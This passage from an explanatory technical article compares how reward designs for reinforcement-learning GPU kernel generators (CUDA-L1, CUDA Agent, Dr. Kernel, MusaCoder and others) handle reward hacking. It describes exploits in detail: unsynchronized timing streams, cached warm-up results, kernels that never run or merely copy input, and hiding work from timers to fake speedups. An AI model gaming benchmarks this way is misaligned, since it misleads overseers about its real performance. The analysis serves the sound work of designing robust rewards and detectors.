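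The earlier kernels come from a database of all the successful ones, sorted into buckets by score. The system draws two different buckets and takes a random kernel from each. The probability of drawing bucket i first is:

P(i) = exp((s_i − μ_s)/τ) / Σ_j exp((s_j − μ_s)/τ)

Here s_i is the average score in the bucket, μ_s is the mean of all the bucket averages, and τ is a temperature that controls how strongly the draw favours high scores. Subtracting μ_s does not change the draw, because it multiplies every term in the numerator and denominator by the same factor, exp(−μ_s/τ), which cancels. Li and colleagues subtract it to keep large scores from dominating the selection, but a false 50x can still dominate because only the differences between scores matter, and it is far above the rest.

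For example, if five buckets have scores of 1, 1.2, 1.4, 2 and a false 50 from an exploit, and the temperature is 1, the exploit's bucket enters practically every prompt. If a cap reduced its score to 3, it would still enter about 82% of prompts, compared with 40% if the system drew two of the five buckets uniformly at random. Smoothing doesn't prevent this, since Li and colleagues describe it only for the rewards that go into GRPO.

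An exploit that gets into the prompt appears as the better of two examples, and the model has to work out why it is better. Kevin's training has a similar weakness, because the harness reports a false speedup back to the model within a trajectory. CUDA-L1's database can carry the exploit into any later prompt for the task.

The choice of examples has a large effect on speedup. CUDA-L1 reached a mean speedup of 3.12x with examples chosen by score, but 2.14x with examples chosen at random, which is less than the 2.41x of plain GRPO with no examples. These runs measured speed, not cheating, but they show that the model uses what the prompts contain.

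### From 17.7x to 3.12x

Li and colleagues first reported a mean speedup of 17.7x over the 250 KernelBench tasks, with a maximum of 449x. They later revised the mean to 3.12x and the maximum to 120x.

The first figures drew criticism on the paper's discussion page at Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and papers. One user reported that a group of independent testers had found serious benchmarking errors in every problem they examined. These included unsynchronized timing of extra streams, results cached during warm-up, and weak baselines. The user also tried five randomly chosen kernels. After correcting the measurements and removing speed settings that PyTorch already offers, the user found speedups below 1.5x. Five kernels are a small sample, and with a revised median of 1.42x, more than half of the kernels would be below 1.5x anyway.

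Li and colleagues replied that they had fixed the time synchronization issue and added comparisons with stronger baselines. They didn't directly attribute the lower mean to the timing fix, but their paper comes close to doing so. It attributes an artificial overall speedup of 18x, almost exactly the mean first reported, to the stream exploit. The stronger baselines cannot explain the drop, since the 3.12x speedup is still measured against ordinary PyTorch.

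The early results also show that a false speedup can reproduce on different hardware. Li and colleagues tested the same kernels on other types of GPU and first reported mean speedups of 19.0x on the RTX 3090, 16.5x on the L40 and 13.9x on the H20. After the revision, these fell to 2.51x, 3.13x and 2.38x. If the timing exploit inflated the original means, it worked on several generations of hardware, and testing on a second GPU of the same type was unlikely to expose it.

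The ten largest speedups still account for 43% of the revised mean, and the other 240 tasks average 1.86x. Li and colleagues drew their training data from the same 250 tasks, so the results don't measure performance on new ones. Some of the gain comes from CUDA graphs, a feature that records a series of GPU operations and replays them with less overhead. When the reference used CUDA graphs too, the median speedup fell to 1.20x, and CUDA-L1 was faster on 147 of 229 tasks.

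The 120x kernel at the top of the list is for a task that runs a 3D convolution followed by several other operations. One of them takes the minimum of each value and 0, and the next limits the result to values between 0 and 1, so with these settings the answer is always zero. CUDA-L1's kernel skips the convolution and returns a prepared block of zeros. The output is correct and the time is real, so testing more inputs, using a better timer or running on a second GPU would confirm the speedup. Li and colleagues present the kernel as an impressive discovery, although it doesn't show how to make a convolution faster.

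## CUDA Agent: fixed reward levels in place of the speedup ratio

*CUDA Agent* replaces the speedup ratio with four fixed rewards. A kernel's reward depends on whether it is correct and which of two baselines it beats. Dai, Wu and colleagues, at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, object that the ratio, which Kevin and CUDA-L1 both use, is vulnerable to outliers and favours tasks that are easy to speed up.

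Training started from Seed1.6, a ByteDance model with 230 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active at a time. The 6,000 training tasks are PyTorch programs, most of which combine two operations. The model works on each task as an agent, editing files, compiling its code and running the test and timing scripts for up to 150 turns. After a warm-up on single attempts, the main training stage ran for 150 steps. Dai and colleagues removed training tasks that closely resembled KernelBench's, then evaluated the model on all 250 KernelBench tasks.

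### Four levels

The two baselines are PyTorch's two ways of running a program. Eager mode launches each operation separately. The compiler, torch.compile, first analyses the whole program and merges operations where it can, which usually makes it the faster baseline.

| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| Fails the correctness check | −1 |
| Correct, but not more than 5% faster than eager mode | 1 |
| More than 5% faster than eager mode, but not than torch.compile | 2 |
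| More than 5% faster than both | 3 |

"More than 5% faster" means the kernel takes less than 95% of the baseline's time, so the speedup ratio must exceed about 1.053. If eager mode takes 2 milliseconds and torch.compile takes 1.5, a kernel that takes 1.7 milliseconds earns a reward of 2, and kernels that take 1.4 and 0.1 milliseconds both earn 3.

Limiting outliers helps in PPO, where a second network learns to predict rewards by minimizing its squared error. If that network predicts 1.2 and the harness reports a false 50x speedup, the squared error under a raw-ratio reward is about 2,400, far more than the errors on ordinary kernels. With fixed levels, a prediction between −1 and 3 is off by at most 4, so the squared error is at most 16.

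The bias towards easy tasks arises even when every measurement is accurate. Dai and colleagues report a kernel 73 times as fast as torch.compile on the diagonal-matrix task described earlier, and one 3.59 times as fast on a block of the image classifier ResNet. With the raw ratio, going from 50x to 73x on the first task would add 23 to the reward, while going from 1x to 3.59x on the second would add only 2.59. With fixed levels, the first improvement adds nothing and the second adds at least 1. Standard GRPO would reduce this bias by dividing each task's rewards by their spread, but PPO only subtracts the predicted reward.

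### The ablation

To test the levels, Dai and colleagues trained another version of the model with a raw speedup reward. The reward was torch.compile's time divided by the kernel's time if the kernel was correct, and −1 if it was incorrect. The table compares both versions with the untrained model on KernelBench.

| Measure | Seed1.6 | Raw speedup reward | Fixed levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 74.0% | 96.8% | 98.8% |
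| Faster than eager mode | 43.6% | 90.4% | 98.4% |
| Faster than torch.compile | 27.2% | 60.4% | 96.8% |
| Mean speedup over eager mode | 0.95x | 1.70x | 2.60x |
| Mean speedup over torch.compile | 0.69x | 1.25x | 2.11x |

The means are geometric and cover only correct kernels. For each task, the figures are for the best kernel the agent found in up to 200 turns.

The two trained versions differ little in correctness, but the one trained with reward levels beats torch.compile on 242 tasks, compared with 151 for the one trained with the raw ratio. Part of that difference arises because the levels directly reward beating torch.compile on as many tasks as possible, whereas the raw ratio also rewards making a few easy kernels extremely fast. The version trained with levels also has a higher geometric mean speedup, which is good evidence that the levels helped the model learn, since they don't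 reward speed beyond the thresholds. However, a geometric mean gives a few extremely fast kernels less credit than an arithmetic mean would, and Dai and colleagues don't report an arithmetic mean.

The gain in CUDA Agent may come from compressing large rewards in general rather than from using fixed levels. Dai and colleagues tested neither a cap nor a logarithm, so their comparison doesn't show that levels are better than either. *DRTriton* (2026), which uses a different training method, found that the raw ratio performed worse than its logarithm.

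The ablation also doesn't measure cheating, since Dai and colleagues report no exploit rate for either version. They describe only the reward as different, so both versions appear to have trained with the same protections. File permissions stop the agent from editing the test and timing scripts, and the agent has no web access. The harness blocks calls to PyTorch's ready-made neural-network functions. It tests each kernel on five random inputs, waits for the GPU to finish before stopping the clock, and averages repeated runs. They also dropped training tasks whose output hardly changes with the input, which rules out shortcuts like CUDA-L1's prepared block of zeros.

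The results suggest that very large false speedups were not widespread in the version with the raw ratio. If a fifth of its correct kernels had measured a false 50x, the other four fifths would have needed a geometric mean of about 0.5x for the overall figure to be 1.25x, even though more than half of them beat torch.compile. The ablation therefore provides little evidence about how fixed levels would perform against a model that had learned such an exploit. Smaller false speedups could have been common in both versions without being obvious in the results.

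### What an exploit earns

With fixed levels, a false 1000x speedup gets a reward of 3, the same as a genuine speedup just past both thresholds, and a larger false speedup gets no more. In PPO this also limits the update, because the advantage is roughly the reward minus the predicted reward. If the predicted reward is 1, a false 1000x speedup has an advantage of about 2 with fixed levels and about 999 with the raw ratio.

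A model still gains by learning an exploit that earns a reward of 3 wherever legitimate kernels usually earn less. Dai and colleagues publish success rates for each KernelBench level, which give a rough estimate of the average reward before and after training. Subtracting that average from 3 gives how much more the exploit earns.

| Tasks | Average reward, untrained | Exploit's lead | Average reward, trained | Exploit's lead |
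|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 1.94 | 1.06 | 2.96 | 0.04 |
| Level 2 | 1.04 | 1.96 | 3.00 | 0.00 |
| Level 3 | −0.02 | 3.02 | 2.72 | 0.28 |

These averages are somewhat too high, because the published rates count any gain over a baseline and use each task's best kernel. But an easy exploit would still have a large lead early in training, especially on hard tasks, where the untrained model beat torch.compile only 2% of the time. By the end, cheating would gain little if the measured successes are genuine. With the raw ratio, a false 1000x speedup would keep its lead of nearly 1,000 however good the model became.

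The thresholds also make small false speedups more valuable. If a kernel runs at the same speed as both baselines and an exploit makes it look 6% faster, its reward rises from 1 to 3, whereas Kevin's score would rise only from 1.30 to 1.36. Ordinary timing noise has the same effect near a threshold, so the reward can be sensitive to errors of a few percent even though it is robust to a reading of 50x.

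A slow baseline makes the thresholds easier to pass. The ResNet kernel merges several operations, but it gets part of its 3.59x speedup by switching on TF32, a mode that rounds numbers so that specialized GPU units can multiply them quickly. The instructions to the model list TF32 as a legitimate optimization. But if the baseline runs without TF32, the switch alone could earn the top reward on a task dominated by matrix multiplication. Zhang and colleagues estimate that TF32 makes the PyTorch reference more than 1.5 times as fast on 24% of KernelBench tasks. They didn't re-time CUDA Agent's kernels, so it is unclear how much of its speedup would remain against a baseline that uses TF32.

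Opinions differ on whether lower precision is cheating. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), another kernel benchmark, rejects kernels that compute in a lower precision than the task specifies and then convert the result back. This exploit was the most common one it detected, appearing in 6.4% of submissions.

### No reward for going from 1.1x to 5x

The drawback of fixed levels is that the reward stops rising once a kernel passes both thresholds. A kernel with a 5x speedup earns the same reward as one with a 1.1x speedup.

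For this reason, *CompoundingKernel* (2026), which describes agents that search for fast kernels, rejects a bounded reward. On one of its tasks, the search raised the best kernel's speedup from 6.25x to 27.36x. Fixed levels with a top threshold near 1.05x would have given every kernel in that range the same reward.

CUDA Agent nevertheless reached a higher mean speedup than the version rewarded for speed, possibly because the techniques needed to beat torch.compile, such as merging operations, often produce gains well above 5%. The prompt also calls for the best possible performance ("the faster, the better!") and for continued optimization after the agent reaches the 5% minimum. The agent sees its timings as it works, and the evaluation keeps its fastest kernel. Both trained versions presumably had the same prompt, so it can't explain the difference between them, but it may explain why the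 model kept optimizing past the 5% threshold even though doing so earned no extra reward.

### Ranking detected exploits below failures

*iCoder-27B* (Yang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses fixed reward levels with group scoring instead of PPO. A coding agent ran most of the model's development, including the choice of rewards. The first pilot rewarded any numerically correct answer that contained a kernel in Triton, a language for writing GPU kernels in Python. The model learned to wrap ordinary PyTorch code in a nominal kernel, or to add a kernel that only copied its input to its output.

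In the final scheme, a correct kernel with a speedup above 1.05x earns 1, any other correct kernel earns 0.5, code that compiles but gives wrong results earns 0.2, and code that doesn't compile earns 0.05. A detected exploit earns 0, whatever its output. Subtracting a fixed penalty could have left exploits with a higher reward than ordinary failures, in which case training would have kept reinforcing them.

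The small gap between 0.05 and 0 matters because Yang and colleagues divide by the standard deviation. Suppose 15 answers in a group of 16 fail to compile and the other is a detected exploit. The exploit's reward is only 0.05 lower, but its advantage is −3.75. If failures also received 0, every advantage in the group would be 0 and the model would learn nothing from the exploit. The levels help only against exploits that the harness detects. As in the Kevin example, an undetected exploit that is the only success in its group still gets a large positive advantage.

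Yang and colleagues also found that the ban on PyTorch code rejected legitimate KernelBench answers, because that benchmark lets a model replace some operations and leave the rest in PyTorch. So they kept the ban only for tasks that explicitly require it.

### A continuous score from 0 to 1

Tehrani, Emara and colleagues, of the company Makora, limit the reward without dividing it into levels. In *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, an incorrect kernel scores 0. A correct kernel with speedup s over torch.compile scores:

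r = 1 / (1 + exp(−(1 + s − 1.8)))

The 1 inside the parentheses is a bonus for correctness, and 1.8 is an adjustable shift. The function flattens gradually as the speedup grows.

| Measured speedup | Score |
|---|---|
| Near 0x | 0.31 |
| 1x | 0.55 |
| 2x | 0.77 |
| 3x | 0.90 |
| 5x | 0.99 |
| False 1000x | 1.00 |

Raising the speedup from 1.1x to 5x adds 0.41 to the reward, so training still rewards improvements to a kernel that already beats the baseline. But a false 1000x speedup scores 0.43 more than a real 1.1x speedup, whereas CUDA Agent's levels would score them equally if both also beat eager mode.

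The shift controls this trade-off. Raising it from 1.8 to 3 would lower the score for a 1x speedup to 0.27 and for 2x to 0.50, while a false 1000x would still score 1. The model could gain more reward from genuine speedups, but the gap between the scores of an exploit and a genuine 2x kernel would grow from 0.23 to 0.50.

With the shift at 1.8, training improved correctness much more than speed. On 264 tasks from an extended KernelBench, the share of kernels that were correct on a single attempt rose from 43.7% to 77.0%, while the geometric mean speedup rose from 0.73x to 0.81x. Tehrani and colleagues attribute this partly to the shift and partly to the harder tasks that the model could solve only after training, which pull the mean down. They did not compare the score with a raw ratio or any other transform.

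The hacks they observed also show the limits of a ceiling on large speedups. In all six kinds, existing PyTorch operators do the computation, while the custom kernel is missing, unused or irrelevant to the result. These hacks inflate the measured speed little or not at all. A hacked program that runs as fast as torch.compile scores 0.55, while a genuine kernel at the trained model's mean of 0.81x scores 0.50. Lowering the ceiling would still leave the hacked program with the higher score.

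Makora therefore relies on detection. A static check sets the reward to 0 if the program's main code doesn't refer to a kernel, either directly or through other functions. This can catch a program that defines a kernel and never refers to it, but not one that discards the kernel's output or calls the kernel only in a branch that never executes. GPT-5 then judges the code using a list of known hacks and a category for new ones. Tehrani and colleagues don't report how often the model attempted these hacks or how many GPT-5 missed.

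## Dr. Kernel and a Stanford AMD project: rewarding useful work and capping at three times

A model can leave nearly all of a task's computation in PyTorch without cheating. Liu and colleagues found that this limited their model, Dr. Kernel, so they added a reward term to discourage it. They also capped the speedup ratio at 3. This cap has a much larger effect than it would under standard GRPO because their training method doesn't divide advantages by the standard deviation.

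Dr. Kernel has versions with 8 and 14 billion parameters and writes kernels in Triton. Liu and colleagues first fine-tuned it on 8,000 examples in which GPT-5 improved a kernel over five turns. They then ran 300 steps of reinforcement learning, with three turns per task and feedback from the harness after each turn.

### Lazy optimization

In an early run, the share of Level 2 kernels that at least matched the reference's speed rose steadily, but the share that reached 1.2x stopped rising after about 100 steps. Liu and colleagues attribute this to "lazy optimization", in which the model writes a correct kernel for a trivial part of the work and leaves the time-consuming operations in PyTorch, so the speedup stays close to 1x. Kevin similarly tended to merge only the quick operations.

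In one example, the model wrote a kernel for a simple summation and left everything else unchanged. A profiler showed that this kernel accounted for 0.014% of the GPU time. In a second example, the model merged most of the operations into its own kernels, which accounted for 86.15%.

A lazy kernel produces a real but small speedup, so it is not an exploit. It also breaks no rule, because the prompt shown on the model's public page, hkust-nlp's *DR.Kernel-8B*, gives the model "complete freedom" to choose which operations to replace. Lazy kernels also arise partly because some operations are hard to speed up. Nvidia's library has highly optimized convolutions that a small model can rarely match, and even the program with the 86.15% share left a convolution in PyTorch.

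### Paying for a share of the GPU time

Dr. Kernel's reward for each turn is:

R = C · [1 + min(T_reference / T_kernel, 3) + T_generated / T_total]

C is 1 if the kernel is correct and 0 if it is not, so the correctness gate applies to all three terms. The last term is the profiling share, the fraction of the program's GPU time spent in kernels that the model wrote. The share cannot exceed 1, and the whole reward cannot exceed 5. Liu and colleagues argue that the limit on the share lets the speedup term dominate, which should keep the model from writing slow code to raise its share.

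The next table tests that argument on a hypothetical task. The reference takes 10 milliseconds, 8 for a convolution and 2 for operations that need little computation, and the GPU is busy throughout.

| Kernel | Speedup | Share | Reward without share | Reward with share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a useless 5 ms kernel to the reference | 0.67x | 0.33 | 1.67 | 2.00 |
| Halves the time of one 0.2 ms operation | 1.01x | 0.01 | 2.01 | 2.02 |
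| Merges all the cheap operations into 0.5 ms | 1.18x | 0.06 | 2.18 | 2.24 |
| Rewrites the convolution in 12 ms | 0.71x | 0.86 | 1.71 | 2.57 |
| Rewrites the convolution in 6 ms | 1.25x | 0.75 | 2.25 | 3.00 |

The model gains nothing by keeping the whole reference and adding a useless kernel, because the speedup ratio and the share then always sum to 1 and the reward stays at 2 however long the extra kernel runs. Slowing down a kernel that does real work lowers the reward, as the last two rows show. Above the cap, however, a kernel can become slower without losing any speedup reward and gain a little from its larger share.

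However, the speedup term doesn't always dominate. A convolution that slows the program down gets a larger reward from the share term than a 1.18x speedup does. That may help a model learn, because it rewards attempts at the time-consuming operation before they produce a speedup. But it also penalizes a model for leaving a well-optimized convolution alone, which is often the right decision.

The share doesn't detect exploits either. If a program skips the real computation and launches one trivial kernel, that kernel accounts for almost all its GPU time. With a false speedup of 3x or more, the program earns close to the maximum reward of 5.

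Liu and colleagues also use the share to filter the training samples. They keep a sample with this probability:

p = clip((share − 0.3) / 0.1, 0, 1)

Training ignores every sample with a share below 0.3, keeps half of those at 0.35 and keeps all of those above 0.4. In the table, the filter would discard the lazy kernel, but also the one with a genuine 1.18x speedup.

### The leave-one-out advantage

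Liu and colleagues give two reasons for capping the ratio at 3. The cap guards against timing artifacts, and it rarely lowers the reward for a real speedup because models at this level rarely achieve larger ones. How much the cap protects training depends on how rewards are converted into advantages.

For each task, the model produces 16 separate three-turn attempts. As in Kevin's training, the return of a turn is its own reward plus the later rewards in the same attempt, but with no discount. Training then compares each turn with the same turn in the other attempts:

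A_i = G_i − (sum of the other returns) / (N − 1)

G_i is the return of attempt i at that turn, and N is the number of valid attempts that reached it.

*Back to Basics* (2024), which applied this method to language models, credits it to a 2019 paper by Kool and colleagues. The probabilities of all possible answers sum to 1, so an update that pushed every answer up equally would cancel out. Subtracting a baseline therefore leaves the average update unchanged, as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the answer being scored. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that leaving the answer's own reward out of the baseline meets this condition exactly. The ordinary group mean includes that reward with a weight of 1/N, which shrinks the average update by the same fraction.

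The shrinkage is 6% for 16 attempts and 25% for 4. With a fixed group size, the shrinkage only makes each step slightly smaller. In multi-turn training, some attempts end early or run out of context, so later turns can have smaller groups and more shrinkage.

In Liu and colleagues' comparison, the GRPO run levelled off after about 200 steps, while the leave-one-out run learned more steadily and scored higher at every turn. Their formula for GRPO omits the division by the standard deviation. If the run also omitted it, the two methods would differ only by a factor of 16/15 in full groups, which seems too small to explain the gap.

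For the cap, the missing division matters more than the choice of baseline. The next table shows a single turn with 16 attempts, one of which is an exploit with a false speedup of 100x and a share of 1. The exploit's reward is 5 with the cap and 102 without it. Because the advantage isn't divided, removing the cap raises the exploit's advantage by the full 97 and lowers the advantage of each of the other 15 attempts by 6.5.

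| Kernel | Reward | Leave-one-out, cap of 3 | Leave-one-out, no cap | GRPO, cap of 3 | GRPO, no cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure (eight) | 0 | −1.51 | −7.97 | −0.90 | −0.31 |
| Lazy, 1x, share near 0 (four) | 2 | +0.63 | −5.84 | +0.37 | −0.22 |
| Well merged, 1.4x, share 0.8 (three) | 3.2 | +1.91 | −4.56 | +1.13 | −0.17 |
| Exploit, false 100x | 5 or 102 | +3.83 | +100.83 | +2.27 | +3.87 |

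Without the cap, the exploit's leave-one-out advantage is 26 times as large, and training strongly discourages every legitimate kernel in the group. With the cap, training encourages the well-merged kernels, but it encourages the exploit twice as strongly as any of them.

The cap also limits how much false reward earlier turns receive. If the first two turns of an attempt fail and the third uses the exploit, each failed turn's return includes the exploit's full reward, because there is no discount. That reward is 5 with the cap and 102 without it.

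### Hacking with and without the check

Liu and colleagues rely on their harness to catch exploits. In an early example, the code included a kernel that never ran, and the program skipped the real computation in PyTorch's default training mode, which inflated its speedup. The harness therefore records which Triton kernels launch and times the program in both training and evaluation mode. If no Triton kernel runs in either mode, the harness marks the answer incorrect.

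With this check on, the hacking rate of the 14B model on Level 2 tasks fell from about 20% at the start of training to about 3%. On Level 1 it was 1.7%, compared with about 10% for AutoTriton, an earlier model whose training required only that the code contain a marker for a Triton kernel. Other differences in training data and methods could explain part of that gap. These rates also leave out hacks the check can't recognise, such as launching a pointless kernel.

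Liu and colleagues also trained the 8B model without the check, leaving the other settings, including the cap of 3, unchanged. Its share of genuine kernels that matched the reference's speed levelled off after only about 50 steps, so the cap did not prevent an early stall. Liu and colleagues give no hacking rate for this run, so it is unknown how much cheating increased.

### Results of the profiling terms

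Liu and colleagues first tested whether unstable training explained why so few kernels reached 1.2x. They discarded samples to which the training software and the text-generating software assigned noticeably different probabilities. This made training more stable but didn't raise the final share of kernels reaching 1.2x. Adding the profiling reward and the filter raised it substantially. A filter with a hard cutoff at 0.3 did worse than the gradual one but better than using no profiling terms.

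*Dr. Kernel* adds the profiling reward first and then the filter, but it shows the comparisons only as training curves, without final scores, so it is hard to measure how much each contributed. Final scores are available for the complete method, and *daVinci-kernel* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also reports a reproduction of it. The table shows the percentage of generated Level 2 kernels that are correct and reach each speedup.

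| Model | Reported by | At least 1x | At least 1.2x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B before reinforcement learning | Liu and colleagues | 8.8% | 5.6% |
| Dr. Kernel 8B | Liu and colleagues | 46.0% | 20.0% |
| 8B before reinforcement learning | Fu and colleagues | 11.8% | 8.6% |
| Dr. Kernel 8B | Fu and colleagues | 26.8% | 9.4% |
| 14B before reinforcement learning | Fu and colleagues | 20.9% | 12.4% |
| Dr. Kernel 14B | Fu and colleagues | 58.5% | 18.1% |

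The profiling terms reduced lazy optimization but did not end it, and most of the improvement still came from kernels that barely beat the reference. In Liu and colleagues' figures, the share reaching 1x rose by 37 percentage points and the share reaching 1.2x by 14. In the reproduction, the 8B model gained 15 points at 1x and less than 1 point at 1.2x. Liu and colleagues' 14B model matched torch.compile on 23.5% of Level 2 attempts but reached 1.2x on only 1.9%.

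Fu and colleagues use the same kind of reward, but also have their model collect reusable techniques from its successful attempts. A technique enters the collection only if it produces a speedup of at least 1.2x when the model tries it again. Unlike a cap, this minimum excludes lazy kernels, but it applies to the collection, not the reward. Their 14B model reached 1.2x on 27.1% of Level 2 attempts. They didn't test the minimum separately.

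One technique the model collected merges the lightweight operations and leaves the convolution to the vendor's library. This produced a correct kernel in all eight samples on a task with a transposed convolution, at a speedup of 1.24x. Dr. Kernel produced a correct kernel in five of eight samples, at about the same speed. Small custom kernels around a library operation can therefore be good engineering, and a low profiling share doesn't prove that the optimization was lazy.

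### The same cap without the profiling share

Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *Toward Better HIP Kernel Generation for AMD GPUs* describes a project that adopted Dr. Kernel's advantage formula and basic reward but not its profiling share. HIP is AMD's counterpart to CUDA, and models' training data contains much less HIP code than CUDA code. The developers started from Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, fine-tuned it on a synthetic set of kernels, and trained it with rewards measured on AMD's MI350X GPUs. The model writes four candidates per prompt and gets up to three more attempts at each one that fails.

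The reward for a correct kernel grows with its speedup over PyTorch, up to a cap of 3x. The developers give no reason for the cap. With only four candidates in a group, a false speedup has a large effect on the other candidates' advantages. Suppose a correct kernel earns 1 plus its speedup ratio, and a group contains two failures, a legitimate kernel at 1x and an exploit with a false 100x speedup. Without the cap, the legitimate kernel's advantage is −31.7. With the cap, it is +0.67, and the exploit's is +3.33.

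The developers also clip rewards to within 1.5 standard deviations of the mean of the last 100, to keep abnormal timings from distorting training. CUDA-L1 has a similar clip, but GRPO then normalizes the rewards again. The developers of this project don't normalize rewards after clipping, so the clip directly limits the advantage. It can also be stricter than the cap. If 40 of the last 100 rewards were 0 and 60 were 2, the upper limit would be 2.67, which corresponds to a speedup of 1.67x.

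Reinforcement learning raised correctness on Level 2 from 13% to 60%. About 60% of the correct kernels there matched PyTorch's speed, but none achieved a large speedup. The model had learned to merge operations that take little compute, such as activations and bias additions, but left the compute-heavy ones in PyTorch. The project does not report a hacking rate or a run without the cap.

An upper cap cannot discourage this behaviour, because a kernel with a measured speedup of 1x is already far below it. The risk of failure creates the incentive. A safe kernel at 1x gets a reward of 2, while a rewritten convolution that reaches 1.5x gets 2.5 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. The rewrite has a higher average reward only if it is correct more than 80% of the time, and raising the cap from 3 to 300 would not change that threshold. With Dr. Kernel's extra term and a profiling share of 0.8,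 the required success rate would fall to about 61%. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab proposes adding signals from AMD's profiler to the reward as its next step.

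## MusaCoder: treating implausibly large speedups as failures

When the speedup reward is capped, an exploit that greatly inflates the measured speedup still receives the maximum reward. MusaCoder, from Moore Threads, combines a cap with a rule that can reduce that reward to zero. If a kernel's speedup is implausibly large, the harness counts the kernel as a failure.

MusaCoder has versions with 9 and 27 billion parameters and writes kernels in CUDA or MUSA, Moore Threads' counterpart to CUDA. The developers fine-tuned two Qwen models on kernel-writing examples, then trained them with GRPO in groups of eight, dividing advantages by the standard deviation.

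### The reward

The reward in *MusaCoder* depends on q, the share of random tests that the kernel passes, and on ν, its speedup over PyTorch.

| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| No usable code, or code that fails to compile or run | −1 |
| Uses a forbidden PyTorch operation | −1 |
| Implausibly large speedup | −1 |
| Fails every test | −1 |
| Passes some tests but not all | −0.5 + 0.5q |
| Passes every test and breaks no rule | 1 + λ · min(max(ν − 1, 0), ν_max) |

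The formula has no separate row for implausible speedups, but the text treats them as hard failures, like forbidden operations. In the last row, λ sets the weight of the speed bonus and ν_max caps it. With ν_max at 2, for example, the bonus stops growing at a speedup of 3x. The paper gives no value for λ or ν_max.

A kernel that passes 80% of the tests earns −0.1, and one that passes them all earns at least 1, so passing the last few tests raises the reward far more than passing the earlier ones. Correct kernels aren't penalized for running slower than PyTorch, and earn 1 at either 0.3x or 1x its speed. This leniency suits MusaCoder because its ban on PyTorch is unusually strict. Apart from housekeeping such as reshaping and copying data, the model has to write every operation itself, including the convolutions that Dr. Kernel usually left to Nvidia's library. After training, 88.6% of the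 larger model's KernelBench kernels were correct, but only 15.0% were both correct and more than 1.1 times as fast as PyTorch. Most correct kernels therefore earn little more than 1, which makes a false speedup easy to notice.

The ban also means that copying the reference, which earned a reward of 1.3 in Kevin's training, earns −1 here. One passage in the paper gives the reward for forbidden operations as 0, which conflicts with the formula. A reward of 0 would rank a detected copy above every partly correct kernel.

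### What rejection does to the advantage

The next table compares a cap alone with a cap plus rejection in a group of eight. It assumes λ is 1, the bonus stops growing at 3x, and the harness rejects speedups above 20x.

| Kernel | Reward | Advantage, cap only | Advantage, cap and rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure (two) | −1 | −1.48 | −1.29 |
| Correct, no faster than PyTorch (three) | 1 | +0.16 | +0.69 |
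| Correct, 1.2x (two) | 1.2 | +0.33 | +0.89 |
| Exploit, false 100x | 3 or −1 | +1.81 | −1.29 |

Rejection turns the exploit from the most encouraged answer into one of the most discouraged, and the genuine 1.2x kernels become the most encouraged. Rejection also works when the exploit is the only success in its group, where a cap has no effect. All eight rewards are then −1, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the group.

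These results hold only if the exploit's measured speedup is above 20x. If it is 10x, the harness accepts it, the cap limits its reward to 3, and the advantages are those in the cap-only column. Every false speedup from 3x to 20x gets that same maximum reward. Training can lead the model into this range without giving it the threshold. Some samples will hide all of a kernel's work from the timer and others only part of it, and training will reinforce those that hide an amount the harness accepts.

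A rejected exploit can also gain from a later repair. In the second stage of training, the model gets up to three turns per task and stops when a kernel passes. The reward for the whole attempt is:

R = 0.75 · s₁ + 0.25 · max(s₁, s₂, s₃) + bonus

Here s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the scores of the three turns, and the bonus rewards success in the first or second turn. Training updates the model only on its first answer. Suppose the first answer is an exploit that the harness rejects, and the second is a legitimate kernel that matches PyTorch's speed. The attempt earns −0.75 + 0.25, or −0.5, plus any bonus. If the other seven attempts fail throughout and earn −1, this one has an advantage of 2.65, which the update applies to the exploit code. Any other failed first answer would get the same credit after a repair, so the formula doesn't favour exploits over other failures. But a first answer that scores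 −1 can still get a positive advantage.

Rejection is harsher than a cap on timing outliers. If a disturbance makes a legitimate 1.2x kernel measure 100x, rejection gives it the same reward as a kernel that didn't compile, whereas a cap would give it too much reward once. CUDA-L1's second measurement on another GPU would avoid both errors.

The developers ran five ablations, each removing one part of the training method, such as the first-turn weighting or a filter for outdated samples. None removed the plausibility rule or the cap, and the paper doesn't report how often the rule rejected a kernel. The rule's effect on training is therefore unknown. The final evaluation used the same harness, so an exploit that passed the checks during training would also have counted as a success there.

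### Honest kernels above the threshold

*MusaCoder* describes its limit as "a physically realistic optimization threshold" but gives no number. Choosing one is hard because some legitimate kernels are extremely fast.

CUDA-L1's diagonal-matrix kernel is 64 times as fast as the reference because it avoids multiplying by zeros. If the diagonal matrix has n rows and the other matrix has m columns, the kernel performs nm multiplications and the reference performs n²m. Rejecting speedups above 50x would give this kernel a reward of −1. In a group with seven ordinary correct kernels that each earn 1, its advantage would be −2.65, which would train the model to avoid the best optimization available on the task. With a cap instead, its advantage would be +2.65.

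Raising the threshold to 100x would admit the diagonal-matrix kernel, but also many of CUDA-L1's timing exploits, whose false speedups averaged roughly 48x.

Rejecting implausible speedups also works better on longer tasks, because the same exploit produces a larger speedup there. An exploit that skips all the work and takes 0.01 milliseconds would show a 697x speedup on KernelBench's enlarged ReLU task, where the reference takes 6.97 milliseconds. On the original version, where the reference took 0.013 milliseconds, it would show a 1.3x speedup, which no plausibility rule would reject.

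Rejection works best when the false speedup is far above anything a legitimate kernel can reach. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) had coding agents write kernels for Nvidia's B200 GPU, without training a model. One task was a mixture-of-experts layer, which sends each token through a few of many small networks. Early kernels sometimes showed speedups above 1000x because they returned results stored from an earlier run. The final legitimate kernel reached 92.68x. Any threshold between about 100x and 1000x would have separated the two, while a cap of 3 would have given both the same reward.

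But the threshold would not have worked for the whole project. On another task, which selects the 2,048 most relevant tokens in a text, a legitimate kernel averaged a 1101x speedup and reached 5366x on some inputs. In 69 of the 128 test inputs, the text had no more than 2,048 tokens, so every token qualified and the kernel skipped the scoring that the PyTorch reference still performed. As with the diagonal matrix, the extreme speedup came from skipping unnecessary work in the reference.

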